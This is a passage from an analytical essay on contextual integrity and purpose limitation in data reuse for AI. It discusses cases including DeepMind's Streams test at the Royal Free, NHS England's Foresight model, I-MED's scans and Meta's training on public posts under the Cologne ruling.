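The transmission principle seems more promising. Engelmann and Nissenbaum point out that American health privacy rules specify what recipients may do with information as well as who may receive it. Researchers likewise promise their participants to handle data only in certain ways. On this view, the customer shares her purchase data on certain terms, and the chain can break those terms later without sending the data anywhere. But customers rarely state any terms, so someone has to infer them from the norms of pharmacies.

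Purpose can also enter the analysis through the ends that the context serves. A chatbot that helps customers find the right antacid serves the ends of a pharmacy, but one that the pharmacy chain licenses to car dealers does not. An evaluator can use these ends to judge a reuse she has noticed, but she may not notice it if she is looking for changes in the five parameters.

The most direct solution is to add "use" as a parameter. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formalising the theory, urged her to do this because American privacy rules for health and finance mention use so often. In 2019 Nissenbaum wrote that she was "increasingly persuaded". She gave the example of company takeovers, where a firm that may not receive another firm's data can sometimes get them by buying that firm.

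In *CA-CI*, Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026) add purpose as a sixth parameter. They describe employees who use an internal AI assistant to summarise meetings and draft emails. The employer keeps the logs and the assistant's internal representations of the text, at first for security monitoring. Later, the same people use this data to infer employees' skills and estimate their productivity. The data subjects and recipients are unchanged, and there is no obvious change in the type of information or the transmission principle, but a tool meant to help workers is now used to assess them. Roemmich and colleagues argue that one could usually infer a flow's purpose from its context when Nissenbaum first set out the theory, but that this no longer works for general-purpose systems that carry what they learn from one task to another.

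Whether purpose should be one of the theory's parameters isn't settled. Engelmann and Nissenbaum list the purposes of use among the parameters in their abstract, but the body of the article keeps to the original five. Adding purpose seems right for cases like the employer's, where a description that omits it misses what the workers would object to.

Adding purpose makes contextual integrity look more like purpose limitation, but Roemmich and colleagues compare the new purpose with the ends of the context, which the controller doesn't set. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which concerns AI systems that remember users between sessions, finds that the legal concept of purpose captures only part of what goes wrong when a fact moves from health advice into another setting. A company could describe both sessions as "assisting the user" and report no change of purpose, even though the two settings have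 different norms.

Contextual integrity gives a similar result to the compatibility test for the pharmacy's chatbot. The medical purchases are again the main obstacle, this time because training on them might make customers wary of buying what they need.

### Data derived from other data

The health-risk score is an inference from purchases. In her paper on the "data food chain", Nissenbaum describes how companies usually justify such inferences. They argue that the purchase data is their side of a bargain with the customer, that it is property they may trade, and that calculation alone cannot compromise anyone's privacy. By this reasoning, a medical insurer that bought a fitness-tracking company could predict users' heart disease and handle the predictions under the same loose rules as their step counts.

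Nissenbaum adopts as a general rule neither this view nor the common-sense reverse, that the norms for pregnancy should extend to the vitamins and toiletries that reveal it. The logical or statistical link between two facts does not determine who may receive the inferred one. The pharmacy chain's score is therefore health information flowing to an insurer, even if the chain computed it entirely from purchases of sun cream and antacids.

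The inferences that data makes possible can still be a reason to restrict the data itself. Nissenbaum draws a comparison with fertiliser bombs. Nobody would defend making one on the ground that its components are harmless, and in 2011 the US government proposed registering people who bought more than a set amount of ammonium nitrate. Her privacy example is the Social Security number, which came under tighter restrictions once its role in identity fraud became clear.

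The theory is harder to apply to what Nissenbaum calls data primitives, such as mouse clicks, sensor signals and raw GPS coordinates. A manufacturer of "smart" heating and lighting controls told her that it could not design privacy into its product, because the product recorded only temperature, light and motion. Those readings can show where people are in a building. But people have no norms about motion-sensor signals, because the signals mean nothing to people until someone interprets the data. Nissenbaum concedes that the theory cannot be used to judge such data.

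*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) treats this as a major limitation and extends it to inferred information, concluding that the theory cannot explain many violations that involve AI. The extension seems mistaken, because a pregnancy or a heart condition means a great deal to people however a company learned of it, and norms about it already exist. The theory's real weakness is that it gives little warning before the inference happens. Nissenbaum's remedy is to require companies to open such inferences to inspection and to show that the results do no harm, but outsiders often cannot see enough to check. For this reason, *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), which compares passenger screening in air and sea travel, has to use a separate category of "incomplete flows".

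Engelmann and Nissenbaum also doubt that AI can infer as much as people assume. They describe a study whose researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, sorted them into "depressed" and "healthy", and trained a model to tell the groups apart by the colours in their social media photographs. A clinician diagnosing depression would also interview the patient and take a medical history. Engelmann and Nissenbaum use the term "conceptual overfitting" for forcing a complex concept onto data that are easy to get. This criticism weakens the case for the pharmacy's score if the chain presents it as a measure of health. It matters less to the insurer, which only needs to predict how much a customer will claim and may be able to do that well enough with a crude correlation.

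### Measuring norms with surveys

The procedure depends on knowing the norms, and one way to learn them is to ask people. In a factorial vignette survey, participants rate short scenarios. Researchers vary the details of the scenarios at random so that they can estimate the effect of each detail separately. Nissenbaum cites two large surveys of this kind that she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people's judgments depended on all five parameters.

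Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, got a very different result. They recruited 300 people in the United States who used ChatGPT at least monthly, and showed each of them 30 vignettes, for 9,000 judgments in all. Every vignette began with the participant's ChatGPT conversations being shared with someone. Seven details varied:

- the recipient, such as a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company;
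- the recipient's location (the United States, the European Union or China);
- the purpose, such as advertising, fighting terrorism or training future AI models;
- which conversations the recipient got;
- whether anyone had asked for the participant's consent, or at least informed them;
- whether the conversations were anonymous;
- whether identifying information had been removed.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the uses 37.6 for appropriateness and their own concern 67.3, on average. Collecting data without telling people lowered appropriateness by about four points compared with asking for consent. Leaving in identifying information lowered it by two points, and failing to anonymise by a little over one. The recipient, purpose, location and type of conversation had no detectable effect. Participants rated insurers about the same as hospitals, and advertising about the same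 as research into the risks of AI.

This is awkward for a theory in which the recipient matters so much. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to any sharing of their chats, and that with a new technology they rely on safeguards they already understand. Even the significant effects are small relative to the ratings' standard deviation of about 31 points. Tran and colleagues emphasise consent, but their figures support a weaker claim, because ratings were almost the same when participants were merely informed as when their consent was sought. The vignettes also never said whether participants had agreed.

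The sample was entirely American, with too many men, Democrats and graduates to represent the country. Tran and colleagues also departed from their preregistered plan, and they warn that their cautious analysis may have missed real effects. Because every vignette involved sharing, the survey is weak evidence about a company that trains on conversations it already holds.

Even a better survey would measure only what people expect and accept. If users slowly got used to having their chats sold, the ratings would rise without the practice becoming any more defensible. Nissenbaum's evaluation of interests, values and ends is meant to identify such cases. Computer scientists now use similar vignettes to test language models, though *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) reports complaints that such research often uses the theory's terms but neglects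 its principles.

### Objections

The presumption in favour of established norms makes the theory conservative, as Nissenbaum admits. Critics may object that many practices became established because they suited the powerful. She answers that her evaluation can expose bad conventions as well as bad innovations, but she presents this as a hope, and the result depends heavily on who does the evaluating.

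Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, argues that AI ethics needs some conservatism. Ethicists and companies often treat AI as new ground that requires new principles, and so discard norms that already apply. For example, therapists must keep what patients tell them confidential, but companies that offer mental health chatbots have shared users' data for marketing, and the non-profit Crisis Text Line shared its data with a for-profit spin-off that made customer service software. If a chatbot is part of mental health care, the confidentiality norm already applies, and the company must either follow it or justify breaking it. There seems to be no rule against such sharing only if the chatbot is treated as a new kind of thing. Mussgnug asks for initial respect for existing norms, but accepts that some are unjust and should be abandoned.

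The argument works well for a product sold as therapy, but it is less clear how it applies to a general-purpose chatbot in which people happen to confide. Mussgnug replies that people also move between work, church and friends' homes and have to follow the norms of each. Developers of general-purpose models should meet the same demand, though Mussgnug admits that this is difficult. Mussgnug's position is easier to defend for the reuse of data. A developer may not know where people will use a model, but it can usually find out where the training data came from, and the norms of that setting already apply.

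When no norm governs a flow, Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that its appropriateness may be indeterminate, but they hold that one can still ask whether the flow supports the ends of its context. Nissenbaum had similarly written in 2019 that an evaluator can go straight to interests, values and ends if no earlier practice offers a useful comparison. She adds that other accounts of privacy do no better when no norm applies. This is a fair reply, but the theory loses much of its advantage in such cases. Without a presumption, the evaluator is left with an ordinary moral argument about harms, benefits and values, in which people also disagree about the ends.

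Contexts also overlap. The pharmacy is both a shop and a healthcare provider, and the chain will no doubt prefer to see itself as a shop. Several speakers at PrivaCI (2025), an annual symposium on the theory, argued that digital platforms make this problem worse. Armen Khatchatourov observed that software increasingly assigns people to contexts without their input, and suggested that the theory allow more fluid boundaries. Gianclaudio Malgieri thought it unrealistic to rely on separating contexts that platforms have merged, and proposed stronger protection where the imbalance of power is greater.

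Nissenbaum never committed to a fixed set of contexts, so she can accept that they shift. In the pharmacy, an evaluator could apply the norms of healthcare to test strips and those of retail to shampoo. But the choice of context can decide the outcome, much as the wording of a purpose can under the GDPR. Under contextual integrity, however, the company has no special authority over the choice, and its customers can argue that it chose wrongly.

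Roemmich and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A theory that defers to a context's norms has no firm standard for condemning degrading ones. They propose a minimum taken from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who lists ten capabilities that a dignified life requires, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with others and control over one's environment. Under their proposal, a flow is unacceptable if it foreseeably pushes anyone below the threshold for any of these capabilities, whatever the local norms are. In an earlier version presented at PrivaCI, they also argued that a gain in one capability cannot make up for such a loss in another.

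One example from Roemmich and colleagues is a system that detects fatigue in employees and alerts their supervisors for safety reasons. Restricting access to the data would satisfy many privacy rules. The researchers also ask whether supervisors might treat tiredness as a lack of commitment, or whether the personnel department might use it in performance reviews, and suggest prohibiting that use outright.

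Nissenbaum could reply that her evaluation already includes moral and political values, and that dignity can be one of them. But an evaluator who weighs dignity against other values may decide that the other values matter more, and a threshold is meant to prevent that. Roemmich and colleagues also have some support from Michael Walzer, whose work Nissenbaum drew on. He came to think that separate spheres of life need a thin layer of universal morality beneath them.

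Deciding where to put the threshold is harder. A customer whose premium rises slightly because of the pharmacy's score has probably not lost control over her environment in Nussbaum's sense. A customer who can no longer get insurance at all, and so puts off treatment, may well have. The chain sold the same kind of score in both cases, and it may be unable to predict which outcome a customer will face.

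## Hospital records used to build medical software

In two British disputes over medical records, the people reusing the data wanted to improve healthcare. That makes both cases harder to judge than the pharmacy's sale of health-risk scores.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust that runs hospitals in London, signed an agreement with Google UK, an affiliate of the AI company DeepMind. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, the agreement covered about 1.6 million partial records, including those of people treated in the previous five years. The records identified the patients. DeepMind needed them to test Streams, a phone app that warns doctors and nurses when a patient may have acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Streams compares a patient's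 latest blood test with earlier ones to check whether creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, has risen too fast. The app used a formula the NHS had already adopted and did not use machine learning.

The hospital did not ask patients for consent. The NHS assumes that hospital patients agree to let the staff treating them see their records for "direct care", its term for activities that prevent, investigate or treat illness in an identified person. The hospital argued that the transfer was part of direct care because Streams was meant for those staff.

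Julia Powles, a legal scholar, and Hal Hodson, a journalist, disputed this argument in their 2017 article *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*. They said that direct care requires a relationship between a clinician and a particular patient. DeepMind had no such relationship with most of the people in the records, many of whom had never had the relevant blood test or had left the hospital long before. They also criticised both organisations for telling the public so little about how much data DeepMind was getting.

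DeepMind and the Royal Free replied that the article misrepresented how the NHS uses technology. Hospitals routinely use outside companies' systems to hold patient records. The Royal Free remained the controller, and DeepMind was a processor that could use the data only on the Royal Free's instructions. The app also needed old results to compare with new ones, and nobody could know in advance which patients would develop kidney injury.

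This is a good defence of an app that doctors are using, because a system that held only known kidney patients' records would miss the new cases it was built to find. But DeepMind received the records while it was still testing the app, when no patient's treatment depended on it.

Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, told the hospital in February 2017 that it had transferred the records to test Streams, and that testing was not direct care. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ruled against the hospital on 3 July. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) says the hospital had not adequately told patients that it would use their data in the test. The Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, wrote to the hospital that a patient who had come to the emergency department would not expect an outside company to get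 their record to test an app, however useful the app. The hospital had also failed to show that the test needed 1.6 million records.

HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) reports that the hospital breached at least four principles of the Data Protection Act 1998, which was then in force. The breaches concerned fairness and lawfulness, excessive data, people's rights, and the hospital's control over its processor. The Act also contained a purpose limitation principle, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) did not find that the hospital had breached it.

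This is less surprising after *Digi*, a later case in which the EU's Court of Justice indicated that copying customers' data to a test database was closely linked to serving those customers. Testing a kidney alert for a hospital's patients is similarly linked to treating them. The hospital would have done worse on the other factors in the GDPR's compatibility test, since these were health records, an outside company received them, and patients did not know. Still, the ICO objected mostly to the amount of data and the secrecy. A smaller test that the hospital had explained to patients might well have been acceptable.

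The ICO did not impose a fine. In *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, A&O Shearman doubts that it could have, because the law allowed fines only for breaches likely to cause "substantial damage or substantial distress". The hospital signed an undertaking to find a proper legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit, and Streams could go on using the data. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the hospital's current use of the app was lawful.

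### Why the patients' class claim failed

Andrew Prismall, one of the patients, then sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of a class of about 1.6 million people (Pitt-Payne and Kosmin, 2024). According to Hausfeld's *Prismall v Google*, the claim concerned records that the companies had processed without patients' knowledge or consent between October 2015 and 29 September 2017. It sought damages for loss of control over that information. The High Court struck out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision on 11 December 2024 (*Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, 2024).

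Prismall sued on behalf of a whole group, using a procedure that requires everyone in the group to have the "same interest". He therefore could not rely on facts that were true of only some patients. UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) describes how the judge instead considers the "lowest common denominator" claimant, the member of the group with the weakest case. That could be someone who had visited the hospital once for something minor, leaving almost nothing sensitive in the record, or who had already talked about the visit in public. The whole claim failed because that person would probably lose.

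Norton Rose Fulbright's *Court of Appeal upholds strike out of representative action* (2025) reports the court's view that such claims will always be "very difficult to bring", because each person's reasonable expectation of privacy depends on their circumstances. The court left open whether the companies had wronged any particular patient. A patient with a serious complaint could still sue alone, but few people would risk the cost if, as far as they knew, the use of their records had not harmed them.

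Large groups are less of a problem for contextual integrity, because evaluators using it judge information flows by people's roles. Hospital patients share information on much the same terms whether they come in with a sprained wrist or an overdose, so an evaluator can ask whether giving their records to a software company breaks those terms for all of them. The details of each record matter more when a court decides what each patient is owed.

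### Foresight and the pandemic records

Foresight, the model in the second case, is much closer to ChatGPT than to Streams. Researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London trained it to predict the next event in a person's medical history from the earlier ones. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data covered about 57 million people and over 10 billion events, such as diagnoses, admissions and prescriptions, between November 2018 and December 2023. The project team's slides (Ellershaw, 2025, in *UK AI 2025*) give a figure of about 8 billion events.

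Some of the records came from family doctors, known in Britain as general practitioners (GPs). In 2020 the NHS began collecting GP data for pandemic planning and research. According to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO by the medical confidentiality campaign group medConfidential, the NHS collected the full coded history of every patient in England who had not opted out, for COVID-19 purposes only. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre at the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK) arranged the researchers' access. The project's public register entry, HDR UK's *CCU078*, lists the GP data among 29 data sets it accessed and dates the project's approval to 22 December 2023.

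HDR UK publicised the model in May 2025, and doctors' organisations objected soon afterwards. David Wrigley of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, said GPs had not known that data collected for COVID-19 research was training an AI model (Digital Health News, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners, said GPs are controllers of their patients' data and want to be sure nobody uses it "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). A joint committee of the two bodies asked NHS England, which runs the health service in England, to pause the project and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England paused the project on 29 May, as the health minister Gillian Merron told Parliament (Merron, 2025, in *Medical Records*).

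Hawthorne also said that patients must be able to trust that nobody uses their data beyond what they have "given permission for". But nobody had asked patients for permission, although they could opt out. The terms on which the NHS had collected the records from GPs limited their use to COVID-19.

NHS England defended the project on two main grounds. First, the researchers had worked under a data sharing agreement that the GPs' own advisory group had reviewed. Second, they could use the data only inside the NHS's Secure Data Environment, a closed computer system, and staff had to check any results before those results left the system.

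Merron's answer weakens the first defence. The advisory group gave its advice in June 2020 and July 2021, more than two years before Foresight began. The agreement then let the research consortium approve individual projects through an oversight committee, without sending them to the independent group that advises on access to NHS data. Another ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*, says each project needed approval from the health service's representative on that committee. So someone from the health service did approve Foresight, but the doctors had reviewed only the agreement. The second defence is a good answer to concerns about leaks, but it does not address the doctors' complaint about what the researchers were doing with the data.

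It is hard to say whether Foresight was a COVID-19 project. Its full title calls it a model of patient histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic", and the register entry lists predicting COVID-19 outcomes and preparing for future pandemics as its purposes. To predict the pandemic's indirect effects, such as delayed heart treatment, a model plausibly needs to learn about other illnesses too. But the same entry also raises the prospect of "a single model for all diseases in all individuals", which could screen people for disease or simulate drug trials. NHS England's page lists expansion "beyond COVID-19-related research" as an aim, which suggests that the team knew about the limit and hoped to have it lifted.

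According to the team's slides, the model and its predictions must stay inside the secure environment under the same agreement as the data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to require roughly this of all trained models. If the consortium had kept to this rule, the model could have learned about every disease and still been available only for COVID-19 research.

The project was still on hold in the second half of 2026. Most of what is public about the later events comes from medConfidential, which is openly hostile to HDR UK. Its complaint cites minutes from June 2025 showing that NHS England ended the consortium's power to approve its own projects. The independent advisers declined to support most of the projects then waiting to start. *The Adolescent Health Study*, by medConfidential, reports that the ICO treated NHS England as the controller, accepted its view that Foresight was a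 COVID-19 project, and found that the team had not followed NHS England's rules. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the investigation report does not seem to be public. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model.

In a passage medConfidential quotes from their August 2026 preprint, the researchers say they had trained several versions of the model and tested its predictions of COVID-19 outcomes, but had not asked to export any results before the pause. medConfidential also reports that a new government Direction in 2026 allowed other uses of the pandemic GP data, and that the team has never submitted Foresight to the independent advisers.

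### Whether a shared end is enough

The five parameters show how the flows differ:

| Parameter | Streams test | GP data for the pandemic | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Royal Free patients | Patients in England | About 57 million people in England |
| Sender | Hospital trust | Family doctors | NHS England |
| Recipient | DeepMind | National health service | University researchers |
| Type of information | Identifiable hospital records | Coded GP histories | De-identified records from GPs, hospitals and other services |
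| Transmission principle | On the hospital's instructions, without telling patients | For COVID-19 purposes, with an opt-out | Under a COVID-19 agreement, inside a secure system, without telling GPs |

All three flows serve health, the purpose of their context, and that counts in their favour. But serving health cannot justify a flow by itself, because some practices that patients would hate could also serve health.

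A technology company can be a proper recipient of medical records. DeepMind was right that hospitals depend on outside suppliers, and a supplier that runs a records system under a duty of confidence arguably follows an established norm. But with Streams, DeepMind was developing its own product, and patients who had recovered years earlier were helping to test it without knowing. An evaluator could accept some of this for the sake of quicker treatment. It is harder to see how the secrecy served patients, since it could make them trust their doctors less.

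The supplier's identity matters less in law, as long as the supplier acts on the controller's instructions. In November 2018 Google announced that the Streams team would move from DeepMind to Google's new health division. A hospital that agreed to the move could remain the controller and keep the same purpose, so the move would raise few problems under purpose limitation. Patients might care a great deal that Google, an advertising company, was now more directly involved. Under contextual integrity, this can count as a change of recipient.

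The technology companies are a smaller concern with Foresight. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power, but NHS England says they could not see the data or the model. The doctors would have objected for much the same reasons if the NHS had used its own computers.

Nissenbaum accepts that public health can sometimes override patients' wishes, and a new and deadly virus is one of the strongest cases for doing so. But the exception extends only as far as the emergency that justifies it. Doctors who released records for COVID-19 did not thereby agree to a general research database. If the NHS treats an emergency release as permanent, GPs may hesitate to release records in the next emergency and more patients may opt out, which would damage both research and public health.

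Cathie Sudlow, who led the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, has made the opposing case. In evidence quoted by medConfidential, she told a parliamentary committee that emergency access had clearly brought benefits and that similar access could help with heart disease, cancer and dementia. This is a serious argument, since those illnesses cause enormous suffering. But it supports changing the rule openly, as the 2026 Direction apparently did, much more than it supports reading the old rule broadly while it was still in force.

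Purpose limitation alone might not have stopped Foresight. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and under it university researchers could invoke the presumption that research is compatible with the original purpose. The terms of the pandemic data collection set a stricter limit. Contextual integrity has no general exception for research, and it would treat those terms as the transmission principle.

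### What removing names changes

The launch announcement, NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, said that "personal information has been stripped away" from the records. Purpose limitation does not apply to training on truly anonymous records. But medConfidential says the NHS had only pseudonymised these records, replacing names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers with a code and leaving everything else in place, so they were still personal data.

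In medConfidential's example, the birth dates of a woman's three children are almost certainly unique to her. Anyone who knows those dates and has access to the data could find her record and read the rest of her medical history. This risk is hard to remove without damaging the data, because Foresight learns from the order and timing of events. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the richness that makes health data valuable for AI also makes it "incredibly hard to anonymise", and that such models should stay under strict NHS control. Keeping Foresight in the secure environment was sensible, since the trained model might also contain personal data.

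Between 2020 and 2022 the Australian radiology chain I-MED gave patients' scans to Annalise.ai, its joint venture with the medical AI company Harrison.ai, to train diagnostic software. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) made inquiries after press reports in September 2024, according to its *Statement on closure of preliminary inquiries with I-MED, Harrison.ai and Annalise.ai*. The OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED* (dated 31 July 2025 in I-MED's *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai*) found that I-MED had de-identified the data well enough that they were no longer personal information. The Commissioner closed the inquiries without opening an investigation and presented the case as an example of good practice.

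Australian law restricts the use of personal information for a secondary purpose, but this restriction stopped applying to the scans once they were no longer personal information. The Commissioner therefore did not have to decide whether someone who has a chest X-ray expects a company to train a commercial product on it. De-identification protects patients from being recognised and also takes their data outside purpose limitation, so the question of what they expected does not arise. This gives a company a strong incentive to de-identify data properly, which is good for patients' security, but little reason to tell patients how their data is used.

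According to guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), anonymising personal data is itself processing, so a controller needs a legal basis to do so even if data protection law does not cover later uses of the anonymised data.

De-identification makes a more gradual difference under contextual integrity. It changes the type of information and makes some harms much less likely, so an evaluator should be more willing to accept the flow. But she would still consider who receives the data, on what terms, and whether the practice serves patients. By that standard, I-MED's sharing has a fair amount in its favour, since better diagnosis is a goal of radiology and the recipient had little chance of learning anything about a particular person. The strongest objection is that patients apparently had no say in the sharing.

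Contextual integrity may not apply to perfectly de-identified scans. One of the theory's five parameters is the subject, and truly anonymous scans no longer have one in any useful sense. A patient might still object that a company made money from scans of her body without asking her, or that the software will mostly help people who can afford it. Those could be good objections, but they concern exploitation and fairness more than privacy.

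## Public Facebook and Instagram posts used to train Meta's models

I-MED avoided the rule on secondary purposes by de-identifying its scans. Meta could not do the same, because the posts it wanted for AI training were still personal data after it removed many identifiers. It relied instead on its users having already made the posts public.

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, that it planned to train its large language model on the data of adult users in Europe. On 10 June it announced that training would start on 26 June. The legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch recounts in *AI hot mess* that the privacy group noyb had by then filed complaints in eleven EU countries. The DPC and a consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia also raised concerns, and Meta postponed the training.

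### The opinion the Irish regulator asked for

In September 2024 the DPC asked the EDPB for a general opinion on AI models. It asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, how a company can justify relying on legitimate interests when it develops or uses a model, and what follows if someone trained the model unlawfully. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 in response on 17 December.

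The EDPB accepted that legitimate interests can support AI training if the use passes the usual three-step test. Telling people about the training helps to show that they could reasonably expect it, but meeting the duty to inform them, or mentioning the training in a privacy policy, is not enough on its own.

If people's interests still seem to outweigh the company's, the company can try to change the result with safeguards that go beyond what the law already requires. The Board suggests replacing names with fake ones, waiting between collecting the data and using them, and offering an unconditional opt-out before training begins. An unconditional opt-out requires no reason, whereas under the GDPR's ordinary right to object, people must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

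The Board did not analyze several subjects that it said may still matter for AI models. Two of them, special category data and the compatibility of purposes, were important for Meta.

Meta revised its plan and the DPC recommended further changes. The DPC did not prohibit the training, but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working. On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that training would start on 27 May. It would use what adults had shared publicly since opening their accounts, including profile pictures, comments, photos, videos and posts in public groups, as well as their conversations with Meta's AI.

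### The Cologne judgment

On 12 May, the consumer association applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim injunction. It challenged only the use of public posts, not of conversations with the AI. The court heard the case on 22 May and rejected the application the next day (15 UKl 2/25). In urgent proceedings, a German court makes a summary assessment, and a party only has to show that its version of the facts is more likely than not.

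The court dealt with the compatibility test briefly. Some German writers have suggested that Article 6(4) of the GDPR can itself authorise AI training. The court noted that Meta had not relied on Article 6(4), and thought the article gives no permission by itself in any case. That view is one side of the dispute over Recital 50. Meta therefore needed a legal basis, and legitimate interests was the only candidate.

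A controller can rely on legitimate interests only if it also meets its other duties under the GDPR. The court named purpose limitation as one of these duties, but said the association's objections did not focus on them. It then turned to the three steps of the legitimate interests test.

It found that Meta's aim was clear and real. Meta wanted to offer an assistant that could answer questions in chats, help plan a holiday, draft texts and create images, all adapted to regional customs.

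On necessity, the association proposed that Meta use anonymised data, synthetic data (artificial data that imitate real records) or only people's conversations with its AI. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta credibly showed that it had examined alternatives such as synthetic data and that they were not equally suitable. The association also argued that Meta had to show that it needed each item of data. The court refused to set requirements that nobody could meet, because the EDPB had accepted that legitimate interests can support training.

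Meta's description of its aim helped its case. A company that wants a model to know regional customs can easily argue that it needs posts by people in the region. Meta would have had more trouble showing that it needed those posts for an assistant that simply answers questions.

The balancing exercise was harder. The court accepted that a model may memorise personal data and repeat it to a vast number of users, that Meta could not easily remove data after training, and that adults and schools post pictures of children. But anyone could already see the posts and find them through search engines, so the court expected little new harm from disclosure. It did not count the harm people might later do with the model, such as spreading disinformation, because that harm was not yet foreseeable and victims could take separate action.

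The court also found that users could expect AI training only for posts made from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. Before then, many people did not know that AI systems learn from large amounts of data, and social networks, including Meta's, often took precautions against scraping. The court thought that training an independent model went far beyond the general product improvements users might expect. The Hamburg data protection commissioner, Meta's local regulator in Germany, had also distinguished between earlier and later posts at the hearing, though he preferred 27 May 2025 as the dividing date.

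The court's date is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's warning that informing people of a use does not by itself make them expect it. The date is also odd because Meta postponed the plan soon after announcing it. A user who followed the news closely in July 2024 would have known both that Meta wanted to train on her posts and that it had delayed doing so after regulators objected.

Users' expectations were enough to decide the case in Meta's favour for posts they had made about themselves since that date. They could not have expected the training when they wrote their older posts, but they could opt out or make the posts private, and the court held that this protected them sufficiently. The court also gave Meta's interest more weight because the EU's AI Act aims to make Europe a leader in trustworthy AI. People who appeared in other users' posts might have had no way to prevent training on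 those posts, but the court considered the intrusion fairly slight, partly because Meta was removing direct identifiers and one person's details would probably be lost in so much data.

### What an opt-out protects

Meta informed users by email and in its apps, and gave them about six weeks to object before training began. The court found the objection form easy to use. Pesch strongly criticizes the ruling, but she concedes that Meta arguably gave its users more control than its rivals. Many X users, by contrast, learned from a viral post that X's owner was training a model on their tweets.

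This kind of opt-out protects users who read the email and dislike the plan, but it does much less for those who never open the email or cannot tell what the plan means for them. The court admitted that average users can hardly assess the technical questions involved, and replied that anyone in doubt was free to object. That doesn't help people who didn't notice they had a decision to make. The number of users who read the notice would be a better measure of how well the opt-out works than the layout of the form.

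The opt-out also covers only the objector's own account. If a woman objects and her sister then writes about the woman's divorce in a public post, Meta can still train on that post. Meta acknowledges this in a notice that Pesch found in its privacy centre in September 2025. A person with no account cannot object, and the form does not cover the accounts of schools, nurseries and companies.

An objection also does not remove data from a model that Meta has already trained. Meta told the court it would leave such data out of later training runs, so that the information would gradually fade. This helps somewhat, but it falls well short of what most people would understand by withdrawing their data.

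The EDPB recommends opt-outs as one safeguard among many. In the Cologne case, the opt-out had to make up for the fact that users had no reason to expect the training when they wrote their older posts. If the law required consent, Meta could not use the posts of anyone who failed to respond. Under an opt-out, Meta can use those posts, so inattention disadvantages the users instead of Meta.

### Posts about health, politics and religion

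The court was certain that the training data would contain special category data, so Meta needed both a legal basis and an exception to the GDPR's ban on using such data.

Meta relied on the exception for data that a person has manifestly made public. The Cologne court accepted this for information that users had posted publicly about themselves. If a man writes on his public page that he has diabetes, he must know that anyone can read it. But the exception doesn't apply if his cousin posts the information, because only the man himself can give up the protection.

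The court still allowed Meta to use the cousin's post, reasoning that the ban takes effect only once the person concerned asks for the data to be removed. It took this idea from a 2019 Court of Justice ruling that search engines have to apply the ban only after someone requests it. It also argued that lawmakers recognised in the AI Act that generative models need huge amounts of data, and would have created an exception if they had thought the GDPR made such training impossible.

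This is the weakest part of the judgment. A search engine can stop showing a link soon after a request, but Meta cannot easily remove a fact from a trained model, as the court acknowledged. A person also has to know about the post before she can make a request. The argument from the AI Act could equally support the opposite conclusion. The Act contains an express exception for using sensitive data to correct bias in high-risk systems, which suggests that lawmakers thought such uses needed one. The court said that it might have to refer the question to the Court of Justice in full proceedings.

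### Whether the court should have let training begin

Pesch first criticizes the evidence the court relied on. The court treated statements by a Meta product director as affirmations in lieu of an oath, which are formal statements that are a crime to falsify in Germany. Two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side, told Pesch that the statements lacked the required form. The night before the hearing, the DPC had also said in a one-page press release that Meta had made significant improvements. The release cited no provision of the GDPR, and Pesch thinks the court gave it far too much weight.

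Pesch's sources also say that the judges changed their minds overnight. The association had argued that Meta would breach the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. At the hearing, the judges reportedly called this a clear violation. In the judgment, they held that the ban covers only the deliberate linking of one person's data across services, not putting everyone's posts into one unsorted collection. Pesch accepts that judges may change their minds after a hearing.

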